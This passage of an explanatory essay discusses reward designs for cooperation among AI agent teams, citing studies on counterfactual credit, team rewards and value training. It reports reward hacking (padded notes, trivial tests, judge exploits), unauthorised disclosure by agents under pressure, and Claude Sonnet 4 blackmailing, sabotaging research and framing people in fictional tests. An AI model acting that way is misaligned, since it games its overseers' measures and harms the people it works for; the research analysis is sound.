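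The information rewards avoid the most obvious version of this problem, because a fact that everyone knows brings no reward. But they didn't make agents concise. On three of the new tasks, agents repeated steps in about 85% of conversations both before and after training. The share of conversations in which they failed to recognise when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%. A penalty of 0.01 is small next to a possible gain of more than 1, but a larger penalty might have discouraged agents from repeating a message for listeners who had missed it.

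DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains teams of agents with a reward for the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for the time the team takes (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The penalty counts only the longest chain of steps in which each step had to wait for the one before it. Suppose two agents work in parallel for 10 and 6 minutes, and a lead agent then takes 2 minutes to combine their work. The longest chain takes 12 minutes. If the agent that finishes first spends 3 more minutes on a handoff message, the longest chain still takes 12 minutes, but if the slower agent does so, it takes 15. The penalty therefore discourages messages that hold up the team, but not needless messages from an agent with time to spare.

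On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's teams almost fully succeeded in 30.0% of attempts within 8 hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. On FrontierSWE v2, another software benchmark, teams averaged 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents averaged 28.2%. Both results compare teams with single agents, not teams trained with and without the bonus, so they don't show that the bonus helped.

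A program can't easily calculate the value of a design note, so a developer who wants to reward documentation may need an AI judge with a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. The KwaiKAT Team used such criteria to rate how its coding agent worked. But a judge may give a high score to a note that its reader wouldn't find useful. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge model produced overlong replies, needless clarifying questions and repeated lines. Filtering the dialogue and adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training. A model trained against the stronger judge might still have found different tricks.

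*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each reward added to guide behaviour gives the model something new to exploit. One precaution is to reward a cooperative act, such as writing documentation, only when the main task succeeds. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists a coding method that makes its reward for reasoning depend on the results of running the code. A similar rule for documentation would stop an agent from earning rewards for documenting a broken fix, but not from padding the notes on a working one.

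GRPO strengthens the incentive for exploits like this on easy tasks, because it magnifies small differences in reward when every attempt succeeds. An agent could therefore learn to add a note to every trivial fix, even if the bonus for doing so looks too small to matter.

Agents can also give useful information to the wrong person. *Workerville* tests agents on the same tasks while varying the pressure from supervisors, peers and the agents' own stored memories. The rate of unauthorised disclosure was 16.5% when none of the three encouraged unsafe behaviour and 60.1% when two did. The information rewards were designed for teams whose members may all see everything, so agents trained on them didn't learn when to refuse. A developer who adapted these rewards for a company would also have to include facts that some teammates shouldn't have, and penalise agents for passing them on.

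### Rewards for what the help achieves

Instead of judging the message, a developer can reward its effect on the team. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, give each agent the reward

r = α · r_team + r_local,

where r_team depends on the joint result and r_local on the agent's own part. In their coding set-up, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coding agent's local reward is its own code's pass rate. The testing agent's local reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes.

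A testing agent could earn that local reward with tests so easy that any program would pass them. The team's reward gives it an incentive to write tests that help the coding agent find faults. A larger α strengthens this incentive. If answering a question lowers an agent's local reward by 0.02 and raises the team's reward by 0.05, the agent's total reward rises by 0.03 when α is 1 but falls by 0.01 when α is 0.2.

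The method also has an agent produce four candidate actions from the same starting point at every turn, and training compares only these four with each other. But each candidate's score comes from that turn, so training would probably not reward help that becomes useful several turns later.

The trained teams reached 96.0–99.5% accuracy on long planning tasks, compared with 14.0–47.0% for single agents trained by RL. Average gains on coding were much smaller, at 3.9–7.6%. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 without tuning it, so these results don't show how much the mixture of rewards contributed.

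With a team reward, an agent that did nothing useful still gets rewarded when the team succeeds. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, address this with a form of difference reward. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. The Solver then answers again without the Thinker's reasoning, and the Thinker's credit is the joint result minus this second result.

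In the three-agent software project, a developer could calculate the testing agent's credit for its handoff in the same way. The release agent would deploy the fix once with the testing agent's message about skipped tests, and once with nothing from the testing agent. If a working release scores 1 and a broken one 0, the credit is:

| With the handoff | Without it | Testing agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
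| Works | Breaks | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Works | Works | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Breaks | Breaks | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Breaks | Works | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the release works in 80% of runs with the handoff and 50% without it, the average credit for the handoff is 0.3. Under a shared reward, the testing agent would receive 0.8 on average, including 0.5 that it would have received without the handoff. A confusing message can do harm, as in the last row of the table, and the agent then loses credit by sending it. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how much help is too much.

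The measured benefits are modest. With the GRPO training algorithm, counterfactual credit gave higher scores than a shared reward for all four models on MATH500, a set of math problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On the AMC23 problems, it raised three models' scores by 10 to 15 points and lowered the fourth's by 12.5. With another algorithm, one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The method also requires extra attempts, which are easy to run for a math problem but hard for a software release.

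Li and colleagues also tested whether the Solver used the Thinker's message. When they removed the message from three trained teams, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The message helped, but the Solver could do most of the work without it.

Their alternative, which uses fewer resources, has the two models rate themselves and each other, then uses the ratings to slightly adjust a reward of +1 or −1 for the answer. Its results were similar to those of the other methods. Asking the recipient to rate a handoff seems sensible, but an agent that rates itself has an obvious incentive to inflate its rating.

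### Rewards that cover the next worker

None of these rewards would give the coding agent credit for its design note. The release works equally well without the note, so the note's counterfactual credit is zero, and any tokens it uses lower the agent's reward. To encourage such notes, the reward has to include what happens when someone later changes the code.

Suppose a second agent, which has not seen the first agent's work, must later change the same part of the program. It succeeds 70% of the time with the first agent's note and 40% without it. If the first agent's reward includes w times the second agent's success, the note adds an average of 0.3w. If writing the note reduces the reward by 0.02, the first agent gains from writing it only when w is greater than about 0.07. But if only one note in ten is needed, the expected gain falls to 0.03w and the threshold rises to about 0.67. A developer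 can lower this threshold by including follow-up tasks more often in training than they would occur in practice.

Counterfactual credit could reward worse work if it compared the second agent's success with and without the first agent's note. Suppose the first agent writes clear code, and the second agent succeeds 75% of the time with the note and 70% without it, so the credit is 0.05. If the first agent writes obscure code instead, the rates might be 70% and 40%, and the credit would be 0.3. The first agent would get six times as much credit for worse work because the second agent needs the note more.

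In the method that Li and colleagues use, the comparison run must not depend on anything the agent did in the run it is being credited for. Removing only the note would break this rule, because the agent's code would still be there. A simpler solution is to reward the first agent when the second agent succeeds, which happens 75% of the time with clear code and a note, and 70% of the time with obscure code and a note. Comparing several attempts at the same first task would then favour whichever combination of code and notes helped the second agent most.

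The first agent could still exploit this reward. It might write a very long note that covers every possible follow-up task, so the second agent's reading time should count against the reward. The first agent might also write in a style that suits a copy of itself but not a human engineer. Using different models, and sometimes a person, as the second agent would reduce that risk.

### Training a general disposition

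Developers can't set up a follow-up task for every kind of help, and few would think to include one for a failed backup. They could instead train a broader habit of considerate behaviour and hope that it carries over to situations they didn't train for.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the best evidence that this can work, although they studied serious misconduct and not teamwork. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional tests. The researchers fine-tuned copies on different examples and measured how often they misbehaved:

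| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model avoids the harmful act in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, as misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its intended values.

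If teamwork follows the same pattern, showing an agent thousands of good handoffs may help less than having it explain to people how to hand over work and why a colleague would need the information. The study did not test this. Leaving out a design note is also a less obvious failure than blackmail, and an agent may not recognise that it is making a choice.

The improvements lasted through later RL, but that RL used tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so this doesn't show that a considerate disposition would last through long training on test results, especially if helping lowers the reward. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Jose and Stastny's experiment supports that caution, since their synthetic documents changed how a model described reward hacking but did not prevent the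 wider misconduct that followed it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A developer might use such documents to teach a model that its example handoffs are written out of consideration for the next worker, not to fill in a template.

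Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weak result from the plain examples of good conduct. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' account of the original problem, that safety training made up mostly of ordinary conversations did not carry over to agents with tools. A model that is polite and forthcoming in conversation could likewise neglect its teammates when it works as an agent.

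Cooperation learned in training can also carry over to tasks where it is unwanted. OpenAI suspects that training in groups led its agents to collaborate on tasks where they were supposed to work alone. Examples that teach agents to be helpful should therefore include cases where an agent should leave a teammate's job alone, keep a secret or ask for permission, and should explain why.

### Changing the workflow

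A workflow can make some help automatic. In *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), several agents propose answers to a problem. A central agent sees all the proposals, so no agent can withhold its own or forget to share it. The central agent then chooses one and sends it to everyone before the next round, with a short justification if needed.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a single attempt solved 42.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. The protocol raised this to 59.2% without any training, and training the central agent raised it to 62.9%. Most of the improvement came from the protocol, though part of that gain must come from making many more attempts. Yang and colleagues also found that a single reward for the whole response can reinforce wordiness, which is a reason to train the choice and the justification separately.

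Explicit instructions are easier to add than a new protocol. In the simulated company that Yadav and colleagues tested, three rules helped DeepSeek-R1 a great deal but left o3 far below the best possible performance. Instructions can describe good teamwork, but a model may not follow them if it has an incentive to bargain.

Software can enforce a rule more reliably by refusing a handoff until certain fields are complete. For the three-agent project, the form might ask for:

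- the reason for the chosen fix, and any alternative that failed
- the tests that the agent skipped, and why
- questions from teammates that are still open
- anything a human should know before the release

A form like this would solve the problem of forgetting, and it gives the release agent a place to mention the failed backup. But an agent can write "none" in every field or fill them with text that nobody needs. Human employees report stress under citizenship pressure. With agents, the main danger is that compulsory notes become so long and routine that readers skip them. The form should therefore have few fields, and some should require information that software can check, such as the names of the skipped tests.

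The recipient can check the rest before accepting the work. The release agent could run one of the listed tests, or state what it thinks is unfinished and ask the sender to correct any misunderstanding. This could have exposed the broken promises that Khatua and colleagues found in *CooperBench*. DeepSeek's team software has some of these features. Its agents edit one shared copy of the code, a task board records each job's owner and dependencies, and the lead agent reviews and tests the combined changes before finishing.

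Checks take time, so they aren't worth adding to every handoff. If one handoff in ten omits something, each omission takes an hour to fix, and a check catches half of them, the check saves an average of 3 minutes per handoff. A 5-minute check would take more time than it saves, so it would be worth adding only if the omission could also harm customers or lose data. Developers shouldn't rely on an agent's initiative to report predictable dangers such as a failed backup, because the backup software can alert the engineer directly.
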